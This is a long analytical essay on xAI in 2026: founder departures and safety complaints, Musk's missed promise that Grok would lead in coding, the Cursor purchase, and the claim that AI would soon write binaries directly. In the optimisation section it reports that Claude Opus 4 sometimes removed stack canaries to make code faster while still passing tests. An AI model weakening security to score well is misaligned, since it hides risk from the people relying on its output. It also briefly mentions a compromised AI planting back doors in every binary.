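Field's source did not say how many people xAI removed from its safety staff, or when. In a lawsuit filed later, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit in June. Kim is seeking damages, but he made his allegations in court and under his own name, which gives them more weight than an anonymous quotation. If his allegations are true, the conflict over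 safety predates the reorganisation by about five months.

Musk replied to the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. The article is a poor source for the details because it claims that "only 12" of xAI's founders remained, when xAI started with twelve.

In his reply, Musk didn't address the former employees' claim that nobody was checking models before release. If safety is everyone's job and no one in particular can hold up a launch, each engineer can easily assume that a colleague has checked. The idea behind his reply is still sensible, because a small safety department can become an excuse for everyone else to stop thinking about safety, and engineers who build a model are well placed to notice its faults.

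In the recorded meeting, the speakers did not discuss model safety, including misuse, harmful images and testing for dangerous abilities. They came closest when they talked about the quality of Grok's answers, including having experts judge whether results were correct and reducing political bias and hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). The omission was odd, given that Ba, who had overseen safety, announced the same day that he was leaving. Musk did not name anyone to take over Ba's safety work.

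None of this shows that Wu or Ba left over safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* connects the departures to safety in its headline, but Field does not identify either of her sources as a founder, and neither Wu nor Ba mentioned safety in his farewell. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* groups the two with people who left rival companies that week over ethical concerns. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had written a two-page resignation letter with footnotes, and Zoë Hitzig had explained in The New York Times that she was leaving OpenAI because of its advertising plans. Wu and Ba gave no comparable explanation, and Tech Brew called their posts amicable-sounding.

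At least one other AI company also publicly lost senior people that week. xAI was more unusual in having lost half its founders in under three years.

### The shares from the merger

A simpler explanation for the timing is money. SpaceX reportedly issued $250 billion in new shares to xAI's shareholders when it bought the company, eight days before the meeting. An employee who owned 0.01% of xAI would have received shares worth $25 million on paper. Entrepreneur's *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company* pointed out that everyone involved had a "big windfall coming" and that investors were keen to fund new AI companies.

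SpaceX did not go public until June, so in February most of this wealth was not yet easy to spend. The Decoder, summarising Field's article, wrote that several former employees were using money from the merger to start companies. Field had written only that employees with shares "ostensibly" had more freedom to fund their own ideas. The prospect of the money may have been enough, particularly for people who could also raise funds from investors.

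The merger probably explains why some people left in February rather than earlier, but it doesn't explain as well why they wanted to leave. Four founders had gone before the deal, and Kazemi quit just before it. People who are rich on paper can afford to leave a job they dislike, but anyone who enjoyed working at xAI or thought it was about to overtake all its rivals would have had good reasons to stay.

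Most of these explanations are compatible, since one researcher could be bored with catching up, unhappy about sexual content, tired of 12-hour days and newly wealthy. The evidence is probably strongest for frustration and the appeal of smaller companies, because people gave those reasons for their own decisions, and Kazemi did so under his own name. The safety evidence is strong about conditions inside xAI but weaker about how many people left because of them.

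### Departures after the reorganisation

Later events count against Musk's explanation, because the departures did not slow once xAI had its new structure, and the people he had just chosen to run it did not stay.

Pohlen, the head of Macrohard, left within weeks. Guodong Zhang, who ran Imagine, announced on Thursday 12 March that he was leaving, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The next day, Electrek also listed Zihang Dai among those who had left. The remaining co-founders were Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. Kroiss told people during March that he was leaving, and Nordeen, whom Business Insider had described as Musk's "right-hand operator", left on Friday 27 March. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported both exits the following day.

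All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had therefore left within about six and a half weeks of the meeting. Three of them, Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen, were among the four team leaders he had presented there. Musk had picked these three to lead the company's next stage, so it is hard to argue that they were unsuited to it.

Musk later changed his explanation. On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around." He added that Tesla had once gone through a similar rebuilding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*).

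In February, then, Musk's account was that the early team had done well and the company had outgrown it. By March he was describing the early company as faulty from the start. The two accounts could be reconciled if Musk was only being polite in February, but then his remark about stages would not explain the departures. Electrek concluded, more harshly, that Musk was admitting that what he had just sold to his investors was broken.

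His next posts suggest that he blamed xAI's hiring. He wrote that the company had turned down many talented people over the years, some without an interview, and he apologized to them. He and a colleague were going back through the rejected applications. Meanwhile, xAI had hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor.

By May, more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok, not counting founders, had left since the merger, according to several people who spoke to The Information. The total includes layoffs, firings and voluntary exits, again without a breakdown. Fifty people would be about 5% of the headcount TechCrunch gave in February, but probably a much larger share of those who build the models, since xAI had trained Grok 3 with a pre-training team of about 15.

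Some of the 50 went to Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, which is consistent with the idea that early-stage people prefer early-stage companies. Others went to Meta, which is far older and larger than xAI, a company of a thousand people, so a preference for early-stage companies would not explain their moves.

Musk's explanation can still be defended, but only in a form so broad that it would fit any departure at any time and do little to explain why so many happened at once. Founders are early-stage people almost by definition, and every founder except Musk left. A reorganisation can also take longer than a few weeks, especially in a company that has just become part of a much larger one, and the rebuilding that Musk announced in March could count as a continuation.

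In November xAI laid off around 60 people who worked on Imagine, most of the team, within about a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. This was the largest reported dismissal of the year, and Musk's explanation about the company's stage does not fit it. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese report on the layoffs, adds that a few employees stayed to keep the product running and that xAI was putting its resources into coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot.

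xAI dismissed these Imagine employees because its priorities had changed. They were not holdovers from the company's early days; their team was only about fifteen months old. In February Musk had cited the team's quick rise as the example that coding and Macrohard would follow.

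## The promise that Grok would lead in coding within three months

Musk ended the coding presentation by saying that xAI expected Grok Code to be state of the art "in two to three months" from the meeting, or between 10 April and 10 May 2026. He did not name a test for this. He preferred expert opinion to public benchmarks, but benchmarks are the best evidence outsiders have.

Musk also expected coding to rise to first place as Imagine had, so he did not think Grok already led in coding in February. His deadline looked tight by comparison, since the coding team had at most half of the six months Imagine had needed.

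### Models that help to train their successors

According to the transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, Kroiss used to complain about coding models, which had only recently started to produce decent code. He could now describe a problem to one as he would to a colleague who already knew the program, though he still had to review the result.

Kroiss spoke of the models making xAI's engineers ten times more productive. He gave no measurement, and another presenter expected all knowledge workers to produce ten times as much within a few months, so the figure may have been more a slogan than an estimate. He also didn't say which models he meant. Since some of xAI's staff were using Claude, part of any gain may have come from a competitor's product.

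His bigger claim was that the current generation of Grok Code was training the next one, which he called a path to recursive self-improvement. The idea is that engineers give the current model part of the work of building its successor, such as writing the training software, finding bugs or preparing training examples. The team gets more done, so the successor arrives sooner or turns out better. The successor can then take on a larger share of the work on the model after it, which arrives sooner still.

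How far this goes depends on what else takes time. Suppose a new model takes ten months, of which the team spends four on writing and debugging code and six on training runs and everything else. If the current model makes coding ten times faster, the four months shrink to about 12 days and the whole project takes 6.4 months. But if the successor makes coding ten times faster again, the next project is only another 11 days shorter. From then on, almost all the time goes on training runs, which need chips that faster coding does not supply. The colleague who spoke after Kroiss seems to have seen this limit, since he named computing power and energy as probably the main constraint.

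The loop would be much stronger if the models also took over other parts of the job, such as choosing better experiments so that xAI needed fewer of them. To show that the loop was speeding up progress, xAI would need evidence that new models were arriving faster, or improving more each month, with roughly the same staff and compute. A trial in which some engineers worked without the models would test the tenfold claim directly. The coding leaders presented neither that evidence nor results from such a trial.

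xAI did later document a case of one model helping to train the next. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that the company used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the worked examples that Grok 4.6 learned to imitate, and then filtered out faulty ones with automated checks. The older model was producing training data here, whereas Kroiss had described it testing changes to the training system, but both count as one generation working on the next.

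The release record doesn't show the "exponential takeoff" that Kroiss described. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 35 days later on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 40 days after that on 21 September. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that xAI ran on all three models at the same setting, Grok 4.6 gained about 12 points over Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 gained about 5 more. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, and scores often rise more slowly as they approach the maximum. Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model and a longer training run, so even a bigger gain would not have shown how much the loop contributed.

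### How xAI missed the deadline

In March, Musk held another all-hands meeting, about catching up with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The new target was to catch up by the middle of 2026, which was both later and more modest than the promise, made only weeks earlier, that Grok would lead within three months. Kroiss, the head of coding, was also leaving.

xAI's own counterpart to the two agents was Grok Build, which developers install from a command line. But the company was also looking outside for help. It had already hired two people from Cursor, a company whose code editor lets programmers work with AI models from several developers. On 21 April, ten weeks after the February meeting and in the middle of the period when Grok was supposed to take the lead, xAI announced a much larger deal. SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in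 the year, or else to pay $10 billion for the work that the two companies were doing together. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so the price had doubled in about five months.

Grok almost certainly did not lead in coding on 10 May. Two months later, xAI launched Grok 4.5 and called it its most intelligent model so far, designed for coding and agentic work, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). So whatever xAI had in May was probably weaker. Even Grok 4.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on all four coding tests for which xAI later published scores for all three models.

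That comparison is not quite fair to xAI, because the best models available in May may have been weaker than the ones in its August table. But in March Musk was talking about catching up, and Bloomberg reported in its story on the Cursor deal that xAI had fallen behind in coding.

Grok 4.5 also missed the second target, though only by about a week if "the middle of 2026" meant the end of June. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that it was the first model xAI trained with Cursor. SpaceX did not yet own Cursor.

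### Grok's coding scores from July to December

The tests in xAI's announcements cover different kinds of programming. CursorBench is Cursor's own coding test, and its version 4.0 puts more weight on long tasks. DeepSWE tests software engineering, and FrontierCode tests coding. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks in a command-line terminal, and xAI says those in version 4.0 take several hours.

The table below combines scores from the August announcement and the announcement of the next model, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). All scores are percentages. The last column shows Fable 5.1 for the two version 4.0 tests and Fable 5 for the others.

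| Test | Grok 4.5 (July) | Grok 4.6 (August) | Grok 4.7 (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7 | 69.9 | – | 67.2 | 70.5 |
| CursorBench 4.0 | – | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 73 | 70 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6 | 61.3 | – | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7 | 26 | – | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 20.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 |

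Over the summer, Grok narrowed its gap with GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE from 19 points to 2 in under eleven weeks. By late September, Grok 4.7 was second on all three coding tests in xAI's announcement, behind OpenAI's model on one and Anthropic's on the other two. It still trailed Fable 5.1 by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Much of that progress was relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the same model in August and September. By September, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. xAI clearly knew of Astra's results, because the same announcement compares it with Grok 4.7 on general professional work, where Grok comes out ahead, but the coding rows omit Astra. The August table similarly omitted Anthropic's Opus 5. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, pointed out that xAI's more detailed model card gave Opus 5 a score of 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. That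 was well ahead of every model in the August table.

Owen also found that the August figures were unfair to Grok in one respect, because xAI had run Grok 4.6 at its "high" setting while its rivals ran at "max". These settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, and Grok had a higher one available. The 88% in Owen's title is Grok 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the benchmark. Grok scores from the spring and autumn may therefore not be comparable if they come from different versions.

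Grok did take first place once. On 21 August Musk posted that Grok 4.6, at its extra-high setting, had the top score on CursorBench. These were the results he shared, as reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026):

| Model | CursorBench 3.2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (extra high) | 70.8% | $2.81 |
| Fable 5 (max) | 70.5% | $17.32 |
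| Opus 5 (max) | 70.0% | $8.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 67.2% | $5.69 |

The best evidence for Musk's promise is Grok's 0.3-point lead on Cursor's test, a very small margin that came more than three months after the deadline. Cursor ran the test itself, a week after SpaceX bought the company, on a model that had learned from Cursor's own workflow data. This is an obvious conflict of interest, although Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 by 5.5 points on Cursor's next version of the test, which one would not expect from a rigged benchmark.

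Grok's cost is more impressive than its ranking. It did about as well as Fable 5 for a sixth of the price. In September, Grok 4.7 cost $6 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5.1. A business that runs coding agents all day may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model at that price. In its announcement, xAI described Grok 4.7 as at the frontier in "price-performance", which is probably true and is a smaller claim than calling it state of the art.

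Tests from companies that don't sell models are a useful check. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) used ten tasks, such as getting billing right or calculating taxes, from private codebases licensed from real companies. Models could not have seen the solutions on the public internet. Fable 5.1 came first, solving 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra came second. No Grok model led, though ten tasks is a small sample.

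Musk did not claim the overall lead that month either. On 14 September he wrote that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Opus 5.0, not the newer 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news item. He thought Grok 4.9 might match Astra or Fable and that Grok 5 might surpass everything. He was comparing the models in general, not only on coding, but his estimate put xAI two versions away from matching Astra or Fable four months after Grok Code was supposed to lead.

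By early December OpenAI had also released Sol 6.2, which again raised the standard Grok had to beat. The signs from xAI, including its president's remarks to staff in November, still suggested second place at best. *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA* (Miranda, 2026) reported that Musk had confirmed in October that Grok Bot, xAI's own agent, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside other companies' specialised models. xAI would have had little reason to do that if it had the best model for every job, though the article does not single out coding as the reason.

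### The Cursor purchase and OpenAI's restriction

SpaceX exercised its option on 16 June, four days after going public, and completed the purchase on 14 August. It paid the $60 billion entirely in its own shares. The price was nearly a quarter of the $250 billion valuation it had given xAI in February.

The purchase soon put Cursor's access to other companies' models at risk. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands.

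OpenAI's complaint was partly about how xAI had developed Grok. Cursor sends programmers' requests to many models and shows them the answers, so its owner is well placed to collect competing models' output. There is no evidence that SpaceX has used Cursor this way, but OpenAI had a specific reason to worry that it might.

In practice, Cursor's users kept the OpenAI models they already had, and OpenAI extended the deadline when 12 November came. But Cursor lost access to new models, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. According to Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell had good reason to play down the loss, and a figure for older models is weak evidence of how many programmers would have wanted Astra.

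The dispute ended on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that a new agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the editor and adds Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their output, and credited technical progress by both teams.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor "Grok Build", previously the name of xAI's own coding agent. According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), the product kept Cursor's agent harness, the software around a model that gives it files and tools to work with. The name can therefore mislead, because a programmer who uses Grok Build in December 2026 is working in Cursor's software and may well be using OpenAI's model.

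### Whether buying Cursor kept the promise

Musk had forecast that Grok Code would be the best coding model by May. The purchase did not fulfil that promise, because owning a popular editor does not make a model better than its rivals. Having a leading product with Grok in its name is not the same as having the best model, particularly when customers can choose Astra in that product.

The models' later performance makes a better case for Musk. He had said that coding would repeat the rise of Imagine, which took six months. Six months and eleven days after the meeting, Grok 4.6 narrowly led one coding test at a much lower price than its rivals. If he had predicted six months for coding instead of two or three, the forecast would have looked bold and nearly right, at least until the September results.

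Cursor probably deserves some of the credit for Grok's improvement from July onwards, which came in models that xAI had trained with Cursor's help. Nobody can say how Grok would have done without that help, because xAI was adding chips and building larger models at the same time.

The deal is therefore best understood as a replacement for the plan behind the promise. In February, that plan relied on xAI's own chips and models. In April, before the deadline had passed, xAI agreed to a deal that would cost SpaceX at least $10 billion for another company's help. This suggests xAI had little confidence that the loop would put Grok in the lead within weeks.

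Cursor had customers, experienced staff and a record of how programmers work with AI, which would have been worth buying even for a company with the best model in the world. The Cursor deal therefore does not refute recursive self-improvement, or even show that xAI had given up on its own models. xAI may have wanted these assets sooner than it could build them. But the doubling of Cursor's price since November suggests that SpaceX was in a hurry.

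## The prediction that AI would write binaries directly by the end of 2026

In the transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, Musk says that "maybe even by the end of this year" people won't "even bother doing coding", because AI will create the binary directly. He then calls traditional coding an intermediate step that "will not be needed probably by the end of this year". He made this prediction just before promising that Grok Code would lead within three months.

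The prediction combines three claims: that AI can write working binaries without source code, that these binaries run faster than compiled ones, and that people will stop needing source code. Musk used "maybe" and "probably" only for the date. He stated the speed claim as a present fact, saying that AI "can create a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler".

In June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk* (2026) presented the February clip as remarks at "a recent conference", under a headline that coding would be dead by the end of the year, so readers could easily have concluded that Musk had just renewed his deadline. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) correctly traced the remarks to an xAI all-hands meeting. Musk returned to the idea in August. Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026), a one-line Chinese news item, reports him saying that source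 code is about to become like assembly language, and that the next step is to drop it and have AI generate efficient binaries. The item gives no date for this change.

### How a program becomes a binary

This function, in the programming language C, returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```c
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler has to translate it. The compiler splits the text into words and symbols, works out how they fit together, and checks that the result makes sense. If the code uses a function that does not exist, the compiler reports an error at this stage and identifies the line.

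Next, the compiler translates the program into an intermediate representation, a simplified form that isn't tied to one programming language or one type of processor. It then improves this version, for example by doing calculations in advance when the numbers are already available and deleting code that can never run. Finally, it picks instructions for a particular processor and selects which values to keep in registers, the few very fast storage slots inside the processor.

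For the Intel and AMD processors in most servers, a compiler such as GCC turns `larger` into four instructions. Assembly is the readable notation for these instructions. Machine code is the form the processor executes, written here in hexadecimal with two characters per byte.

| Assembly | Machine code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `cmp edi, esi` | `39 F7` | Compare a with b |
| `mov eax, esi` | `89 F0` | Take b as the answer for now |
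| `cmovge eax, edi` | `0F 4D C7` | If a was greater or equal, take a instead |
| `ret` | `C3` | Return to the rest of the program |

The whole function is eight bytes long. In the third instruction, the byte `4D` means "if greater or equal". Changing its last bit gives `4C`, which means "if less", and the function then returns the smaller number. The program still runs without crashing, so nobody would notice until the wrong answers caused trouble.

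A model writing a long program has many chances to make such a mistake. If it got each byte right 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would write `larger` correctly in 99.2% of attempts. It would write a small program of 10,000 bytes correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. Source code also has to be right, but it is much shorter, and the compiler catches many mistakes. A model that could test its binary and try again would have better odds than these.

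A compiler is meant to produce a binary that does what the source code specifies under the rules of the language. Given the same source, settings and version, it produces the same binary every time. Nobody has proved that GCC or LLVM, the two most widely used compiler systems for languages like C, always translates correctly, and both have bugs. But programmers have relied on them for decades, and a smaller C compiler called CompCert comes with a mathematical proof that it translates correctly.

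The most detailed objection to Musk's prediction is based on this reliability. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, which engrlog published in the month of the meeting, argues that a compiler follows rules and anyone can check its output against them, whereas a language model produces a plausible continuation with no guarantee that it is correct. That is true of a model working alone, but less so of one that tests its work. The randomness of a model's output also matters less than engrlog suggests, because the model would only need to write a binary once, and the saved file would behave consistently from then on. However, the problem would return whenever somebody wanted to change the program.

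### What people would lose without source code

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a product. If someone replaced `>` with `<` in `larger`, a reviewer would see one changed character in a function whose name describes what it should do. In a binary, the reviewer would see `4C` in place of `4D`. A bigger edit might also move everything after it, and comparing the two files would then show thousands of differences without explaining them.

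Debugging would be harder for the same reason. When a program crashes, programmers can normally trace the failure to a line of source code. With only the binary, they start from a memory address and have to work out what the surrounding instructions were for.

If AI wrote binaries directly, small edits to a program would require larger changes. To make `larger` accept decimals, a programmer changes `int` to `double` in three places and recompiles. In the machine code, every instruction except the last has to change, because these processors use different registers for decimals and integers.

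Without source code, an AI would have to write a separate binary for each type of processor, and somebody would have to check that they all did the same thing. On the ARM chips in most phones, for example, `larger` becomes three instructions with entirely different bytes. Someone who has the source code only needs to run a different compiler to move a program to another processor.

Security specialists do examine binaries without source code, particularly malware, but the work is slow. A commenter on *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*, a March 2026 post on the programmers' news site Slashdot, warned that an attacker who compromised the AI that writes the code could put a back door into every program it produced, and there would be no readable text in which to find it. After Musk's August remark, the Polish site GRYOnline.pl reported fears, in *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona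 Muska kolejny krok AI*, that people would lose the knowledge of how programs work and that controlling AI would become impossible.

The best reply is that most of these are human needs, and AI might take over the work that creates them. Another Slashdot commenter suggested that perhaps no human would have to find obscure bugs, because an AI could do it. The commenter admitted that this sounded far-fetched, but pointed out that a year earlier people would have said the same about AI understanding human code as well as a programmer. An AI could also translate a binary into readable text for anyone who wanted to inspect it, although the reader would have to trust the translation.

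But source code seems to help AI models as well as people. *Generative Compilation* (2026) tested models that translated programs into Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 got 32% of the translations right. When the compiler checked the code as the model wrote it, 62% were right, and the share with compiler errors fell from 52% to under 3%. A model that wrote binaries directly would lose this help unless it had a substitute.

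A program that compiles can still be incorrect. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), Llama 3.3, an older open model, produced programs that compiled 99.9% of the time when it had access to a compiler, but the tested models' overall scores barely improved.

### Language models that write low-level code

Language models learn programming largely from text people wrote for other people, including code with meaningful names and comments, and online discussions of what the code is for. Compilation removes nearly all of this. Machine code is also awkward to write from start to finish. Many instructions contain distances to other parts of the program, so inserting one instruction can mean changing others far away.

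Machine code is plentiful, and as one Slashdot commenter noted, anyone can make more by compiling existing source code. An AI company could collect millions of programs this way, each with its source and comments attached, and train a model to turn a description directly into a binary. But the model would learn to imitate compilers, so it would need another kind of training to outperform them.

Researchers have mostly tested models on assembly, which is easier to write than raw machine code because a standard tool converts it into bytes. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate 20 short C routines, such as multiplying matrices or rotating an image, into assembly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four main models, produced correct programs 28% of the time for Intel-type processors, 32% for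 RISC-V and 35% for ARM. Most failures were basic errors, such as nonexistent instructions and registers used in ways the processor does not allow. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a historical baseline.

More recent models also struggle with unfamiliar instructions. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 open models on 92 tasks from five programming games, each with its own tiny set of instructions. The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 56 tasks within five attempts. One game has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to another part of the program if the result is zero or less. In that game, 89% of first attempts were not valid programs.

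Pola and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 score the models' plans separately from their code, each out of 3. The plans scored higher than the code in all five games, by almost a full point in the two games with the widest gaps. Many models produced reasonable plans but could not express them in the instructions available. The study left out the leading closed models, which would probably have done much better.

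Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested stronger models in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave coding agents 80 short problems to solve in Brainfuck, a deliberately difficult language with only eight commands. GPT-5.4 solved 79 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64, but the agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly.

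In one case, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, but the code failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck, and the resulting code was 13 times as long and passed every test. When the researchers banned such generators, the number of problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29, and the number Opus solved fell from 64 to 27.

A program that turns readable instructions into low-level code is essentially a small compiler, so two of the strongest models of early 2026 got their best results by adding the intermediate step that Musk expected AI to remove. Brainfuck is an imperfect stand-in for real machine code, however, because machine code has far more instructions and far more examples to learn from.

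### Beating the compiler on speed

Musk's claim about efficiency has better support. Compilers apply general rules and miss improvements that someone studying a single program could find. Earlier software that searched for faster instruction sequences could typically handle only loop-free programs of 15 instructions or fewer.

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied language models to longer programs. The researchers collected 8,072 programs, averaging 130 lines of assembly, and kept 200 for testing. They gave each model a C program and the assembly that GCC had produced from it at a high optimisation setting, and asked it to write faster assembly. If the new version failed a test or ran more slowly, they kept GCC's version and counted the speedup as 1.

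Most models did badly. GPT-5's versions passed all the tests in only 6% of cases. Claude Opus 4's passed in 51.5%, with an average speedup of 1.43 times. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by trial and error, rewarding it for speed only when a program passed every test. The result, SuperCoder, passed in 95% of cases and made programs 1.46 times as fast on average. Keeping the best of eight attempts raised the average speedup to 1.93 times.

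AI can beat a good compiler, at least on short programs from coding competitions, but doing so takes specialised training more than general ability. SuperCoder also started from the compiler's output. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source, it produced no programs that compiled, and the Claude models also did much worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that language models, at least those available at the time, can build on compilers but not replace them.

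Some of the speed may also have come from weakening security. Wei and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes removed stack canaries, which are values a program places in memory to detect a common type of attack. The programs still passed their tests because none of them included an attack. A programmer can also tell GCC to leave canaries out, so any time saved that way doesn't show that the model outperforms the compiler.

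Cost is another common objection. engrlog quotes Glauber Costa, founder of the software company Turso and a longtime Linux contributor, who argued that compiling is a solved problem and that processor time is cheaper than AI tokens. Output from Claude Opus 4.6 then cost $25 per million tokens, so a binary of four million tokens would cost $100. engrlog estimates that compiling all of Linux costs less than a dollar.

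That comparison leaves out the cost of running the program. A company that spends $1,000 a day running a program on servers would save about $315 a day if it ran 1.46 times as fast, so the company would recover the $100 within eight hours. The objection is still right for most software, which either doesn't run enough to justify the expense or changes so often that the company would keep paying for new binaries and new checks.

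### AI that writes compilers

Costa also made a stronger argument, that an AI better at compiling than today's compilers would write a compiler and use it from then on. It would solve the problem once instead of once per program, and the compiler would take little computing power to run and be easier to check. The agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code did much the same on a small scale.

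A few days before Musk spoke, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). It describes how sixteen Claude agents wrote a C compiler for roughly $20,000. They wrote it as ordinary source code, in about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could compile Linux for three types of processor, but its binaries were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.

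Improving an established compiler is difficult in a different way. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found that four leading models from late 2025 struggled with real bugs in LLVM. AI has since improved a great deal, so this is weak evidence of what the best models could do by December.

Language models can also be combined with conventional compilers. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) describes a system in which language models rewrite a program at three levels of abstraction and a normal compiler does the rest. The rewrites are meant to make improvements that the compiler's rules would miss, while the compiler's own steps remain as dependable as before. According to the paper, the rewrites can still contain errors that testing misses.

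Stephen Cass, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, has suggested a more moderate version of Musk's idea, according to Slashdot. AI would skip programming languages made for people and write intermediate code, which a compiler would translate into machine code. Cass thought that writing machine code directly was one level too low, because a compiler is still useful for supporting different processors. He accepted that such programs would be black boxes, but said that people could divide them into parts and test each one. He did not expect even this version to happen soon.

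### Proving that a binary is correct

Nearly every objection to AI-written binaries is partly about trust. People who cannot read a program have to rely on tests, which cover only some of the possible inputs. `larger` takes two 32-bit numbers, so there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, too many for anyone to try them all, and most programs are far more complicated.

Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For `larger`, it could require that the result equal a or b and be at least as large as both. A proof shows, step by step, that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a separate program checks each step. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because a faulty one will fail the check. No proof for the version with the wrong bit could pass, since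 that version returns 3 when given 3 and 5.

The best answer to the critics is probably that an AI could deliver each binary with a proof, so the user would not have to read the binary or trust the AI. Computer scientists have called this arrangement proof-carrying code since the 1990s.

A related method, translation validation, checks whether two versions of a program behave identically. The tool Alive2 does this for changes LLVM makes, and engrlog mentions a project that used it to check AI-written optimisations. But translation validation needs an original to compare with, normally source code. Existing tools also have trouble with complicated programs, and Wei and colleagues relied on tests because no equivalence checker could handle their programs.

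Formal verification used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs in the library first. The result makes it much more plausible that proofs could become routine.

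The Anthropic proofs cover particular security properties, not everything users want a library to do. They show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from one RISC-V library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. `larger` would meet such a requirement even with the wrong bit, because returning the smaller number does not cause a memory error.

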